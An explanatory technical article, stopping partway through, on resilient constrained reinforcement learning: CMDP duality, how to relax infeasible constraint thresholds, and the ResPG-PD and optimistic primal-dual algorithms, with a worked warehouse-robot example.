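# Resilient constrained reinforcement learning: learning a policy and relaxing infeasible constraints together

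## Constrained reinforcement learning and the problem of infeasible thresholds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds requirements that the reward doesn't cover. A warehouse robot rewarded for delivering parcels, for example, may also have to patrol certain aisles often enough. The designer expresses each requirement as a number that the agent must reach. Resilient constrained reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody knows beforehand whether the agent can reach all of those numbers at once. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro of the University of Pennsylvania introduced it in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In a single training run, their algorithms learn both how to act and how far to relax the requirements.

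### The constrained problem

At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Every state-action pair carries a reward $r(s,a)$ and, for each requirement $i$, a utility $u_i(s,a)$, all between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$, smaller than 1, makes later steps count for less. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum

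$$V_r^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and $V_{u_i}^\pi$ is the same sum with the utility in place of the reward. No value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is then the problem

$$\max_\pi\; V_r^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{u_i}^\pi \ge b_i \;\text{ for every } i,$$

where $b_i$ is the nominal threshold, the level the designer first asks for.

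In a toy example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot at each step either delivers a parcel, for a reward of 1, or patrols, for a utility of 0.6. If it patrols with probability $p$, its utility value is $6p$ and its reward value is $10(1-p)$. With a utility threshold of 3, the best policy patrols half the time and earns a reward value of 5. A threshold of 7 is infeasible because even a robot that always patrols has a utility value of only 6.

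Real problems have many states, and with many states the CMDP is not convex in the policy, because averaging two policies does not average their values. For example, suppose an agent in a two-step corridor earns 1 if it goes right twice and 0 otherwise. "Always right" has value $\gamma$ and "always left" has value 0. The policy halfway between them flips a coin at each step and has value $\gamma/4$, not $\gamma/2$.

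Writing the problem in terms of occupancy measures removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure $q(s,a)$ is the discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair, $\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a)$. Values are linear in it, since $V_r^\pi = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. The conditions that make $q$ a possible occupancy measure are also linear, since they require the time spent in each state to equal the probability of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the flow into it from all state-action pairs. The CMDP therefore becomes a linear program in $q$, and dividing $q(s,a)$ by the total time in $s$ recovers the policy. In the corridor, the average of the two occupancy measures is that of an agent that flips a coin once and, if it goes right, goes right again. Its value is $\gamma/2$, the average of the two policies' values. Eitan Altman's monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*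 (1999) treats discounted problems this way, presenting the linear program first and then the Lagrangian approach.

### Multipliers as prices

To write down the linear program one needs the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learner usually does not have. Most practical methods therefore go through the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(V_{u_i}^\pi - b_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

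The weight $\lambda_i$ is the Lagrange multiplier of constraint $i$. For fixed multipliers, maximizing $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the combined reward $r + \sum_i \lambda_i u_i$, so any standard algorithm can be used.

At the optimum, a multiplier equals the reward value gained per unit of loosening its constraint. Lowering the robot's threshold from 3 to 2.4 lets it deliver 60% of the time, which raises its reward value from 5 to 6. The gain is 1 for a loosening of 0.6, so the multiplier is 5/3. With this multiplier, a patrol step is worth $5/3 \times 0.6 = 1$, the same as a delivery.

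Nobody knows the right prices in advance, so primal-dual methods search for them. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the loop in its plain form. First find a policy that does well on the combined reward. Then compare each utility with its threshold and update

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_i - \eta\,(V_{u_i}^\pi - b_i)\big\},$$

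where $\eta$ is a step size. A missed threshold raises the weight on that utility, and an exceeded one lowers it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same alternation, so the recipe has hardly changed.

The robot example also shows a weakness of the loop. When the weight $\lambda$ is below 5/3, the best response is to deliver all the time, so the utility value is 0 and $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ is above 5/3, the best response is to patrol all the time, and $\lambda$ falls. Over many rounds the robot patrols half the time, as it should, but no single round's policy does this. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the behavior generated by the running loop satisfies the constraints in the long run and earns nearly optimal reward. They also warned that one cannot stop the loop at some round and keep that round's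 policy.

For any $\lambda \ge 0$, the maximum of $L$ over policies is at least the best constrained reward, because the added terms are never negative for a policy that meets the thresholds. The dual problem looks for the $\lambda$ that makes this upper bound smallest. Strong duality means that the smallest bound equals the best constrained reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved strong duality for CMDPs with bounded rewards, despite the non-convexity. They used the fact that a weighted average of the occupancy measures of the best policies for two sets of thresholds meets the same weighted average of the thresholds and earns the same weighted average of the rewards. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the thresholds, and strong duality follows from standard duality theory. Altman, in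 *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown that the primal and dual linear programs have no gap under suitable conditions.

The theorem of Paternain and colleagues needs one more condition, strict feasibility, also known as the Slater condition: some policy $\bar\pi$ must satisfy every constraint with room to spare, $V_{u_i}^{\bar\pi} \ge b_i + c$ for some $c > 0$. The same margin keeps the prices finite. Put $\bar\pi$ into the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers $\lambda^\star$, and strong duality gives

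$$V^\star \;\ge\; V_r^{\bar\pi} + c\sum_i \lambda_i^\star, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i \lambda_i^\star \le \frac{V^\star - V_r^{\bar\pi}}{c},$$

with $V^\star$ the best constrained reward value. A thin margin allows very high prices. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to limit how much reward a looser constraint could bring.

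Strict feasibility is often considered a harmless assumption. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods for constrained MDPs*, call it mild because designers usually know some policy that satisfies the constraint comfortably. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which studies problems with several agents, still assumes it. This justification is reasonable for one modest requirement, but it weakens as more requirements compete for the same time or money.

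### What happens when no policy meets the thresholds

If the robot's threshold is 7, every policy falls short by at least 1, so the multiplier grows by at least $\eta$ in every round. Once the multiplier passes 5/3, the robot patrols at every step. It then makes no deliveries and its reward value stays at zero, but it still doesn't meet the requirement. The dual problem has no solution because the upper bound is at most $10 - \lambda$, which decreases without limit as $\lambda$ grows.

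With more states the collapse is usually less abrupt, but it has the same cause. Maximizing $r + \lambda u$ is the same as maximizing $u + r/\lambda$, and the second term shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. Eventually the reward only breaks ties between policies that are equally good for the utility. Ding and colleagues saw this in a simulated monitoring task where a robot had infeasible thresholds for the time it had to spend in two areas. A non-resilient algorithm produced a policy that neglected the third area, where the robot received the reward.

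Capping the multiplier stops its growth but doesn't solve the problem, because a value chosen for numerical stability then determines what the robot does. In the toy case, the robot only patrols if the cap is above 5/3 and only delivers if it is below 5/3.

Thresholds can cause problems even when they are feasible. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) considers a constraint that may leave no slack. On CarGoal1, a simulated driving task, the multiplier could never decrease when the tolerance was zero, but a small positive tolerance let it decrease after it had penalized the policy too heavily early in training.

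With a single constraint, feasibility can be checked first. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) notes that it suffices to solve an unconstrained problem with the utility as the reward. Several constraints are harder to check because each may be feasible alone even when they are not feasible together. Suppose the robot has two aisles, each worth a utility of 0.6 per step of patrol, and each with a threshold of 4. Either aisle alone could reach 6, but the two values together can never exceed 6, and the thresholds add up to 8. The sum of the two multipliers then grows by at least $2\eta$ per round. A joint check would reveal the conflict, but it would require solving another learning problem and would not determine which threshold to relax or by how much.

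### Why the thresholds are often unknown

Ding and colleagues motivate their method with two applications. In the first, $m$ users share a total budget $B$. Each user $i$ has a reward and a consumption, and the planner maximizes the average reward while holding each user's consumption below an allotment $\bar c_i$. In CMDP form, the utility is the negative of consumption and the threshold is $-\bar c_i$. But the planner has to choose the allotments, so the problem can't take them as given. The example does not fit the method perfectly, because the relaxed problem the paper solves has no separate constraint for the total $B$. The cost of relaxation would have to limit the sum of the allotments instead.

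The second application comes from preference-based reinforcement learning, where the rewards come from human feedback. Each preference gives one reward signal, and another signal measures how much the humans disagree. To make the agent explore, the designer maximizes the disagreement signal while keeping the value of each preference above some threshold. People's preferences vary, and no one can know beforehand how far each preference should be satisfied, or which thresholds can be met together.

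*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies thresholds that are unknown to the agent and vary randomly with the environment, like the safe limits on a road that a self-driving car has never seen. The agent observes noisy samples of the thresholds and averages the recent ones over a window that lengthens during training. With these estimates, its total shortfall in reward and its total constraint violation both grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes. The analysis assumes that some policy meets the estimated thresholds with room to spare. It also assumes that a correct threshold exists for the agent to estimate, whereas in the budget and preference examples the threshold is only a designer's first request, and the open question is how much to relax it.

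### The idea of resilience

The word "resilient" comes from ecology. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished two properties that earlier work had conflated. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, while resilience is its ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships between its parts. One of Holling's examples is the spruce budworm, an insect in eastern Canada's forests. It is rare for decades and then, after a run of dry years, breaks out and destroys the mature balsam fir. The outbreaks keep the fir from crowding out spruce and birch, and young fir grows back afterward. These large swings in population allow the forest to persist.

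Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Control*, applied the idea to control engineering, where people often used "resilient" and "robust" interchangeably. They describe robust systems as "hard to break" and resilient ones as "easy to fix". A robust controller meets its requirements with a chosen probability, but its design does not govern how badly it fails the rest of the time. A resilient controller may violate a requirement, but incurs a penalty that depends on the size of the violation. They illustrate the difference with a shepherd who can see only 90% of a field. The robust plan, which tolerates a 20% chance of failure, keeps the shepherd as close to home as that tolerance permits. The resilient plan sends the shepherd on a longer walk to the middle, so that a sheep out of sight is never far out of sight. If every violation incurs the same penalty, whatever its size, the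 resilient problem becomes the robust one. They also acknowledged that a resilient controller may break requirements it could have met. Their simulated quadrotor exceeded its thrust limit early in a flight because that improved performance.

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, applied the idea to supervised learning, with constraints on average losses, and tested it on image classification and on training across clients with different data. They relax each constraint according to its difficulty, which they define as the sensitivity of the main objective to that constraint. This version loses part of Holling's meaning. The control version had a separate relaxation for each possible disturbance, whereas here nothing disturbs the system and training settles on one relaxation per constraint. The method instead withstands a badly chosen specification. *Every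 Sample Counts* (2026), which applies a relaxation of this kind to the fine-tuning of language models, explains the name in the same way.

Ding and colleagues extended the approach to CMDPs, where a policy's actions also determine which states it will face later. They kept the principle of loosening a threshold until the marginal gain in reward no longer exceeds the marginal cost of relaxation, and used the occupancy measure to get around the non-convexity. Their method requires strict feasibility only for some relaxed version of the thresholds. This is a much weaker condition, since any threshold below the maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$ can be lowered until every policy satisfies it easily. They gave two primal-dual algorithms with proven convergence rates, to their knowledge the first such guarantees for constrained policy search with uncertain thresholds.

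## The resilient equilibrium: how far to relax each constraint

To loosen a threshold until the gain in reward no longer exceeds the cost, one has to know how the best attainable reward changes as the thresholds move. Ding and colleagues first absorb each threshold into its utility, by setting

$$g_i(s,a) = u_i(s,a) - (1-\gamma)\,b_i .$$

Subtracting $(1-\gamma)b_i$ at every step lowers the discounted sum by exactly $b_i$, since $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Hence $V_{g_i}^\pi = V_{u_i}^\pi - b_i$, and the nominal constraint becomes $V_{g_i}^\pi \ge 0$. The relaxation $\xi_i$ replaces that zero, which gives the optimal value function

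$$V^\star(\xi) = \max_\pi\; V_r^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{g_i}^\pi \ge \xi_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

The effective threshold is now $b_i + \xi_i$, so a negative $\xi_i$ loosens the constraint and a positive one tightens it. If no policy meets the shifted constraints, $V^\star(\xi) = -\infty$. The set $\Xi$ contains every relaxation $\xi$ for which at least one policy meets the shifted constraints.

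As an illustration (the numbers are not from the paper), take the warehouse robot again, which earns either a reward of 1 or a utility of 0.6 at each step. Suppose the designer now asks for a utility value of 8, although at most 6 is attainable. Each unit of utility value costs the robot 5/3 of reward value, so

$$V^\star(\xi) = 10 - \tfrac{5}{3}\,(8+\xi) \quad\text{for } -8 \le \xi \le -2 .$$

To the right of $-2$ the problem is infeasible. To the left of $-8$ the constraint no longer matters, and $V^\star$ stays at 10.

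### The shape of the optimal value function

For every CMDP, $V^\star$ never increases with $\xi$, because raising a threshold can only remove policies from the allowed set.

The second is that $V^\star$ is concave, which follows from the same mixing of occupancy measures that Paternain and colleagues used. For two feasible relaxations $\xi$ and $\xi'$ and any weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

$$V^\star\big(\theta\xi + (1-\theta)\xi'\big) \;\ge\; \theta V^\star(\xi) + (1-\theta)V^\star(\xi').$$

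The same mixture shows that $\Xi$ is convex, since anything between two feasible relaxations is feasible.

The slope of $V^\star$ is minus the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose $\lambda \ge 0$ is a multiplier for the problem shifted by $\xi$, meaning that $V^\star(\xi)$ equals the maximum over policies of $V_r^\pi + \sum_i\lambda_i(V_{g_i}^\pi - \xi_i)$. Now insert the policy that is best for some other relaxation $\xi'$. It has reward value $V^\star(\xi')$ and utility values of at least $\xi'$, so

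$$V^\star(\xi) \;\ge\; V^\star(\xi') + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\xi'_i - \xi_i).$$

Rearranged, this means a line through the graph at $\xi$ with slope $-\lambda$ never lies below the graph. Such a slope is called a subgradient of $V^\star$ at $\xi$, and $\partial V^\star(\xi)$ is the set of all such slopes. Ding and colleagues also prove the converse, that every subgradient is the negative of a multiplier.

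The graph has one subgradient at each point where it is smooth, but many at a corner or endpoint. In the robot example, the subgradient is $-5/3$ everywhere between $\xi = -8$ and $\xi = -2$. At $\xi = -2$, where the graph ends, any line with slope $-5/3$ or steeper touches it from above, so every multiplier from $5/3$ upward is valid. At the corner $\xi = -8$, the valid multipliers run from 0 to $5/3$.

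### The equilibrium condition

The designer supplies the other half of the comparison, a convex relaxation cost $h(\xi)$ with $h(0) = 0$. A resilient equilibrium is a relaxation $\xi^\star$ at which the slope of the cost is also a slope of the optimal value function:

$$\nabla h(\xi^\star) \in \partial V^\star(\xi^\star), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \nabla h(\xi^\star) + \lambda = 0$$

for some multiplier $\lambda$ of the problem shifted by $\xi^\star$. Loosening constraint $i$ by a further small amount $\epsilon$ would add about $\epsilon\lambda_i$ to the cost and gain at most about $\epsilon\lambda_i$ in reward value.

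Ding and colleagues took this definition from Hounie and colleagues, who require $h$ to be convex. Both the conference version and the preprint of Ding and colleagues' paper call $h$ "concave" in the formal definition for CMDPs. This must be a slip, because the paragraph before it introduces $h$ as convex and the proofs rely on convexity. If $h$ were concave, each further unit of relaxation would add less to $h$ than the one before, so a point where the slopes match could be the worst choice instead of the best.

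The definition also requires that $h$ never increase with $\xi$. The quadratic cost $h(\xi) = \alpha\|\xi\|^2$ used in the experiments violates this for positive $\xi$, where it penalizes tightening. This causes no problem because multipliers are never negative, so $2\alpha\xi_i = -\lambda_i$ rules out a positive $\xi_i$.

An equilibrium exists because the two slopes move toward each other as a constraint loosens. Each further unit of loosening raises $h$ by at least as much as the last, because $h$ is convex, and raises the reward by no more than the last, because $V^\star$ is concave. In general, the difference $V^\star(\xi) - h(\xi)$ is concave and has a maximum on the closed and bounded set $\Xi$. At the maximum, zero is a subgradient of the difference, which is the equilibrium condition. If $h$ is strictly convex, so that the difference is strictly concave, there is only one maximum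 and therefore one equilibrium. Without strict convexity there may be many. For example, if the designer made $h$ rise by exactly 5/3 per unit of loosening for the robot, every $\xi$ from $-8$ to $-2$ would be an equilibrium.

With the quadratic cost, the condition can be solved for the relaxation:

$$\xi_i^\star = -\frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}.$$

The constraints that reduce reward the most per unit of utility are relaxed the most. Suppose the robot must also patrol a second aisle, where each step of patrol yields a utility of only 0.3. Gaining a unit of utility there reduces the reward value by 10/3, compared with 5/3 in the first aisle, so the second threshold drops by twice as much as the first, as long as neither relaxation reaches a corner. Chamon and colleagues found the same proportionality in their control version, where the relaxation is also inversely proportional to the probability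 of the disturbance.

### The robot with an impossible threshold

For the threshold of 8 and $h = \alpha\xi^2$, the condition is $2\alpha\xi = -5/3$, or $\xi = -5/(6\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this gives $\xi = -4.17$, which lowers the effective threshold to 3.83. The robot then patrols about 64% of the time and earns a reward value of 3.61.

A higher $\alpha$ penalizes loosening more heavily, so the robot patrols more. At $\alpha = 5/12$ the formula gives $\xi = -2$, the smallest relaxation that restores feasibility. For any larger $\alpha$, the relaxation stays at $-2$ and the multiplier rises to $-2\alpha\xi = 4\alpha$, which is 4 at $\alpha = 1$. These values are valid because any multiplier from 5/3 upward is valid at the corner.

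At this corner the robot patrols at every step and makes no deliveries, just as it does under an ordinary primal-dual method when the threshold is infeasible. The resilient version has the algorithmic advantages of a finite multiplier and a well-defined solution, but the robot's behavior is no better. To get a compromise between patrolling and delivering, the designer has to choose $\alpha$ below 5/12, a bound that depends on the slope of $V^\star$, which nobody knows before training.

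### One problem for the policy and the relaxation

The equilibrium condition is not a recipe, because $V^\star$ is unknown and computing it at a single point already means solving a CMDP. Ding and colleagues therefore put the cost into the objective and optimize both unknowns together:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\xi}\; V_r^\pi - h(\xi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{g_i}^\pi \ge \xi_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

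With the best policy for a fixed $\xi$, the objective is $V^\star(\xi) - h(\xi)$. By the existence proof, maximizing this difference over $\xi$ gives an equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium maximizes the difference, because a concave function has its maximum wherever zero is a subgradient. Hounie and colleagues state this equivalence for supervised learning.

The Lagrangian of the joint problem splits into two parts:

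$$L_h(\pi,\xi;\lambda) = \Big[V_r^\pi + \sum_i\lambda_i V_{g_i}^\pi\Big] - \Big[h(\xi) + \sum_i\lambda_i\xi_i\Big].$$

For fixed multipliers, the first bracket is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a combined reward. The second depends only on the relaxation and is minimized where $\nabla h(\xi) = -\lambda$, which is the equilibrium condition again. Neither part requires knowing $V^\star$.

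The remaining question is whether the right multipliers exist. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not cover infeasible thresholds, because it assumes strict feasibility. The joint problem only needs a pair $(\bar\pi, \bar\xi)$ and a margin $c > 0$ with

$$V_{g_i}^{\bar\pi} - \bar\xi_i \ge c \quad\text{for every } i.$$

This is much easier to satisfy because $\bar\xi$ can be chosen freely. For the robot with the threshold of 8, the policy that always patrols has $V_g = -2$, so setting $\bar\xi = -3$ gives it a margin of 1.

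The proof of strong duality is geometric. Each pair $(\pi,\xi)$ gives a point whose coordinates are the objective $V_r^\pi - h(\xi)$ and the margins $V_{g_i}^\pi - \xi_i$. These points, together with every point that is no better than one of them in any coordinate, form a convex set, because occupancy measures can be mixed and $h$ is convex. The point with all margins zero and objective $V_h^\star$, the optimal value of the joint problem, lies on the boundary of this set, since otherwise some feasible pair would have a higher objective.

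The whole set therefore lies on one side of a plane through this point. The plane's coefficients cannot be negative, because the set extends downward without limit. The objective's coefficient also cannot be zero, because $(\bar\pi,\bar\xi)$ has a positive margin in every constraint, and a zero coefficient would make that impossible. Dividing by this coefficient turns the others into multipliers for which $L_h$ never exceeds $V_h^\star$, so the upper bound from the dual problem is exact.

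The same pair limits the multipliers, just as a strictly feasible policy does in an ordinary CMDP:

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^\star \;\le\; \frac{V_h^\star - \big(V_r^{\bar\pi} - h(\bar\xi)\big)}{c}.$$

In the robot example with $\alpha = 1$, the optimal value is $0 - (-2)^2 = -4$. The policy that always patrols, paired with $\bar\xi = -(2+c)$, gives a bound of $\big((2+c)^2 - 4\big)/c = 4 + c$. The true multiplier is 4, so the bound is nearly exact when the margin $c$ is small. In an ordinary CMDP, a small margin could allow very large multipliers, but here the penalty for relaxing the constraint a little further limits them.

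In the example's dual problem, the cost stops the multiplier from growing forever. When $\lambda$ is above 5/3, the robot always patrols, and without relaxation the upper bound is $-2\lambda$, which falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows. Choosing the best $\xi$ adds $\lambda^2/4$, so the bound becomes $-2\lambda + \lambda^2/4$. Its minimum is $-4$, the optimal value, at $\lambda = 4$. This calculation lets $\xi$ take any value between $-10$ and 10. Ding and colleagues restrict it to $\Xi$, which leaves the optimal value unchanged but makes every $\lambda$ from 5/3 to 4 a minimizer, although only $\lambda = 4$ satisfies $\nabla h + \lambda = 0$.

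### Thresholds that could have been met

The joint problem does not check whether the nominal thresholds are feasible. With $\alpha = 1$, the resilient method sets $\xi = -5/6$ even though the threshold of 3 is attainable. This lowers the threshold to 2.17 and raises the reward value from 5 to 6.39. This improves the joint problem's objective because the gain of 1.39 in reward value exceeds the relaxation cost of 0.69.

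| Nominal threshold | $\alpha$ | Relaxation $\xi$ | Effective threshold | Reward value | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (unattainable) | 0.1 | −8 | 0 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 8 (unattainable) | 0.2 | −4.17 | 3.83 | 3.61 | 1.67 |
| 8 (unattainable) | 1 | −2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 (attainable) | 0.2 | −3 | 0 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 3 (attainable) | 1 | −0.83 | 2.17 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| 3 (attainable) | 10 | −0.08 | 2.92 | 5.14 | 1.67 |

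This happens because the quadratic cost has zero slope at zero, so the first small relaxation adds almost nothing to it. A constraint can keep its nominal threshold only if zero is a valid multiplier, meaning that loosening the constraint would gain no reward. The equilibrium therefore relaxes every constraint that limits the reward to some extent, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Hounie and colleagues illustrated the same pattern for a single constraint, where an easy requirement barely moves and a hard but feasible one moves clearly.

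Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the effect without removing it. To keep the robot within 1% of its threshold of 3, $\alpha$ must be about 28. With the same $\alpha$ and the unattainable threshold of 8, the multiplier would be about 111, and the combined reward would be almost entirely utility.

The table also shows that a designer can benefit from exaggerating a request. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a designer who asks for 3 gets no patrols, while one who asks for 8 gets a utility value of 3.83. The nominal threshold is only the point from which the method starts penalizing relaxation. Units matter for a similar reason. If the designer records the utility of patrolling as 0.3 per step and halves the threshold from 3 to 1.5, the requirement is unchanged, but the multiplier doubles. With $\alpha = 1$, the method then drops the requirement entirely.

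Whether this is a fault depends on what the threshold means. If it is a first guess at a sensible division of time, then trading some patrols for deliveries is the purpose of the method. If it is a safety limit, a violation the robot could have avoided is hard to defend. Chamon and colleagues proposed treating critical requirements separately, with a fixed penalty for any violation regardless of its size, but the resulting problem is not convex, and they left open how to solve it. In the CMDP setting, the designer could instead hold $\xi_i$ at zero for the critical constraints and relax only the others. The strict-feasibility condition would then again require a policy that meets all the critical thresholds at once with some margin.

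## The two primal-dual algorithms and what is proved about them

The joint problem has three unknowns: the policy, the relaxation $\xi$ and the multipliers. The first algorithm of Ding and colleagues, the resilient policy gradient primal-dual method (ResPG-PD), updates all three by a small step in every iteration. It adds the update for $\xi$ to an earlier method for fixed thresholds.

### One iteration of ResPG-PD

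The algorithm starts with a policy that gives every action the same probability, and with $\xi_0 = 0$ and $\lambda_0 = 0$. Each iteration begins by evaluating the current policy. This yields its utility values $V_g^{\pi_t}$ and the Q-function of the combined reward $r + \lambda_t^\top g$. The Q-function $Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of that reward when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi_t$ afterward. Three updates follow, all using the numbers from iteration $t$:

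$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s) &= P_\Delta\big[\pi_t(\cdot\mid s) + \eta\, Q_t(s,\cdot)\big],\\
\xi_{t+1} &= P_\Xi\big[\xi_t - \eta\,(\nabla h(\xi_t) + \lambda_t)\big],\\
\lambda_{t+1} &= P_\Lambda\big[\lambda_t - \eta\,(V_g^{\pi_t} - \xi_t)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ maps a point to the nearest point in the allowed set. For the policy, that set contains the probability distributions over actions.

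The policy update shifts probability toward actions with a higher Q-value. The relaxation update loosens a constraint while its multiplier exceeds the rate at which loosening increases the penalty $h(\xi)$, and tightens it when the multiplier is smaller, so the relaxation stops changing only where $\nabla h(\xi) = -\lambda$. The multiplier update is the ordinary one, but uses the relaxed threshold instead of the nominal threshold.

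Formally, the relaxation stays in $\Xi$, the set of relaxations that some policy can meet, but this set is unknown before training. The starting point $\xi_0 = 0$ lies outside it when the nominal thresholds are infeasible. Ding and colleagues describe projecting onto intervals, which is consistent with the bounds $|\xi_i| \le 1/(1-\gamma)$. Using these bounds instead of $\Xi$ does not change the optimal relaxation, because a relaxation that no policy can meet is never optimal.

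The multipliers stay between 0 and $2C_h$, where $C_h$ is the bound on the optimal multipliers from strict feasibility. Any policy can be used to compute such a bound. For the warehouse robot with the unattainable threshold of 8 and $h = 0.2\,\xi^2$, the policy that always delivers has a reward value of 10 and $V_g = -8$. With $\bar\xi = -9$, it has a margin of 1 and $h(\bar\xi) = 16.2$, so its objective is $10 - 16.2 = -6.2$. No objective can exceed 10, so $C_h = 16.2$ is a valid bound, though the true multiplier is 5/3.

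The first three updates for this robot, with a step size of 0.1, are below. The patrol probability is $p$, and $V_g = 6p - 8$.

| Iteration | $p$ | $V_g$ | $\xi$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.450 | −5.30 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.415 | −5.51 | −0.050 | 1.030 |
| 3 | 0.396 | −5.62 | −0.151 | 1.576 |

At first the multiplier $\lambda$ is zero, so only deliveries count and the robot patrols less. The relaxation $\xi$ does not change, because its marginal cost is also zero. The utility value is 5 below the threshold, so $\lambda$ rises by $0.1 \times 5$. In the second update, the multiplier starts to loosen the threshold, by $0.1 \times 0.5$. In the third, $\xi$ moves to $-0.05 - 0.1\,(-0.02 + 1.03) = -0.151$, where $-0.02$ is the slope of the relaxation cost, which pulls $\xi$ back toward zero. The fourth update raises $\lambda$ above the break-even value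 of 5/3, and the robot then patrols more.

### A guarantee on averages

Theorem 3 in the paper concerns a run of $T$ iterations with step size $1/\sqrt{T}$, for a relaxation cost whose gradient changes at a bounded rate $L_h$ (which is $2\alpha$ for $h = \alpha\|\xi\|^2$). It bounds two quantities:

$$R_{\text{opt}} = \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[V_h^\star - \big(V_r^{\pi_t} - h(\xi_t)\big)\Big], \qquad R_{\text{vio}} = \sum_i\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\xi_{i,t} - V_{g_i}^{\pi_t}\big)\Big]_+ .$$

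The first is the average gap to the best objective $V_h^\star$, and the second is the sum of the average violations of the relaxed constraints, where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Both are at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the constant does not depend on the number of states or actions.

The proof tracks distances to an optimal solution. Whenever the current policy earns less combined reward than the optimal one, the policy update moves it closer, up to an error that shrinks with $\eta$. The sum of these gains over the run cannot exceed the starting distance. The same argument works for $\xi$ because $h$ is convex. Together, the two arguments bound the gap plus the violations weighted by the multipliers.

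To bound the violations alone, the proof applies a penalty of $2C_h$ per unit of violation. Violating a constraint can raise the objective by at most $C_h$ per unit, so at least half of the penalty remains after subtracting that gain, and a small total implies small violations. This is why the algorithm allows multipliers up to $2C_h$ rather than $C_h$.

The printed bound on the reward side is too small. In both the conference version and the preprint it reads

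$$R_{\text{opt}} \le \frac{m\,\big(7 + (L_h+1)^2\big)}{\sqrt{T}},$$

with $m$ the number of constraints. The last line of the proof in the appendix has a factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ on most of its terms, which the theorem keeps for the violation but omits here. For the robot with $\alpha = 0.2$, the printed formula promises an average gap below 0.1 after about 8,000 iterations. With the missing factor of 100, the number is about 80 million.

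The appendix also seems to omit another $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term, as well as the distance from $\xi_0$ to the optimal relaxation. None of these corrections changes the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate, since each omitted piece is a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$.

### What averages hide

$R_{\text{vio}}$ averages over rounds before taking the positive part, so a round in which the robot patrols too much cancels one in which it patrols too little. The gap has the same weakness, because a policy that breaks the constraints can earn more than the optimum and offset a poor one. In a test with 400,000 short rollouts, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw an ordinary primal-dual method produce trajectories that were optimal only on average.

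The proof does not establish Ding and colleagues' claim that the best of the $T$ policies is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after order $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations. It averages the occupancy measures of all $T$ policies, and the policy $\pi'$ with this average occupancy measure has exactly the average of their values. Because the relaxation cost is convex, the cost of the average relaxation is at most the average cost. But $\pi'$ need not resemble any policy the algorithm produced, and it may be excellent even if all of those are bad.

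One can still use the result by storing all $T$ policies, drawing one at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. The expected values then equal the averages in the theorem. This is awkward for a robot when each episode matters.

### The optimistic method

The oscillation comes from taking gradient steps on a function that one player maximizes and the other minimizes. Suppose the function is $xy$, where one player chooses $x$ to maximize it and the other chooses $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both take a gradient step at once with step size $\eta$, $x$ becomes $x + \eta y$ and $y$ becomes $y - \eta x$, and the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$. The pair spirals outward because each player responds to the other's previous value.

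The resilient optimistic policy gradient primal-dual method (ResOPG-PD) corrects for this with a prediction. It keeps a real iterate $(\hat\pi_t, \hat\xi_t, \hat\lambda_t)$ and a predicted one $(\pi_t, \xi_t, \lambda_t)$. Each iteration has two steps:

1. From the real iterate, take a step with the gradients from the previous prediction. The result is the new prediction.
2. Return to the real iterate and take the step again, now with the gradients at the new prediction. The result is the next real iterate.

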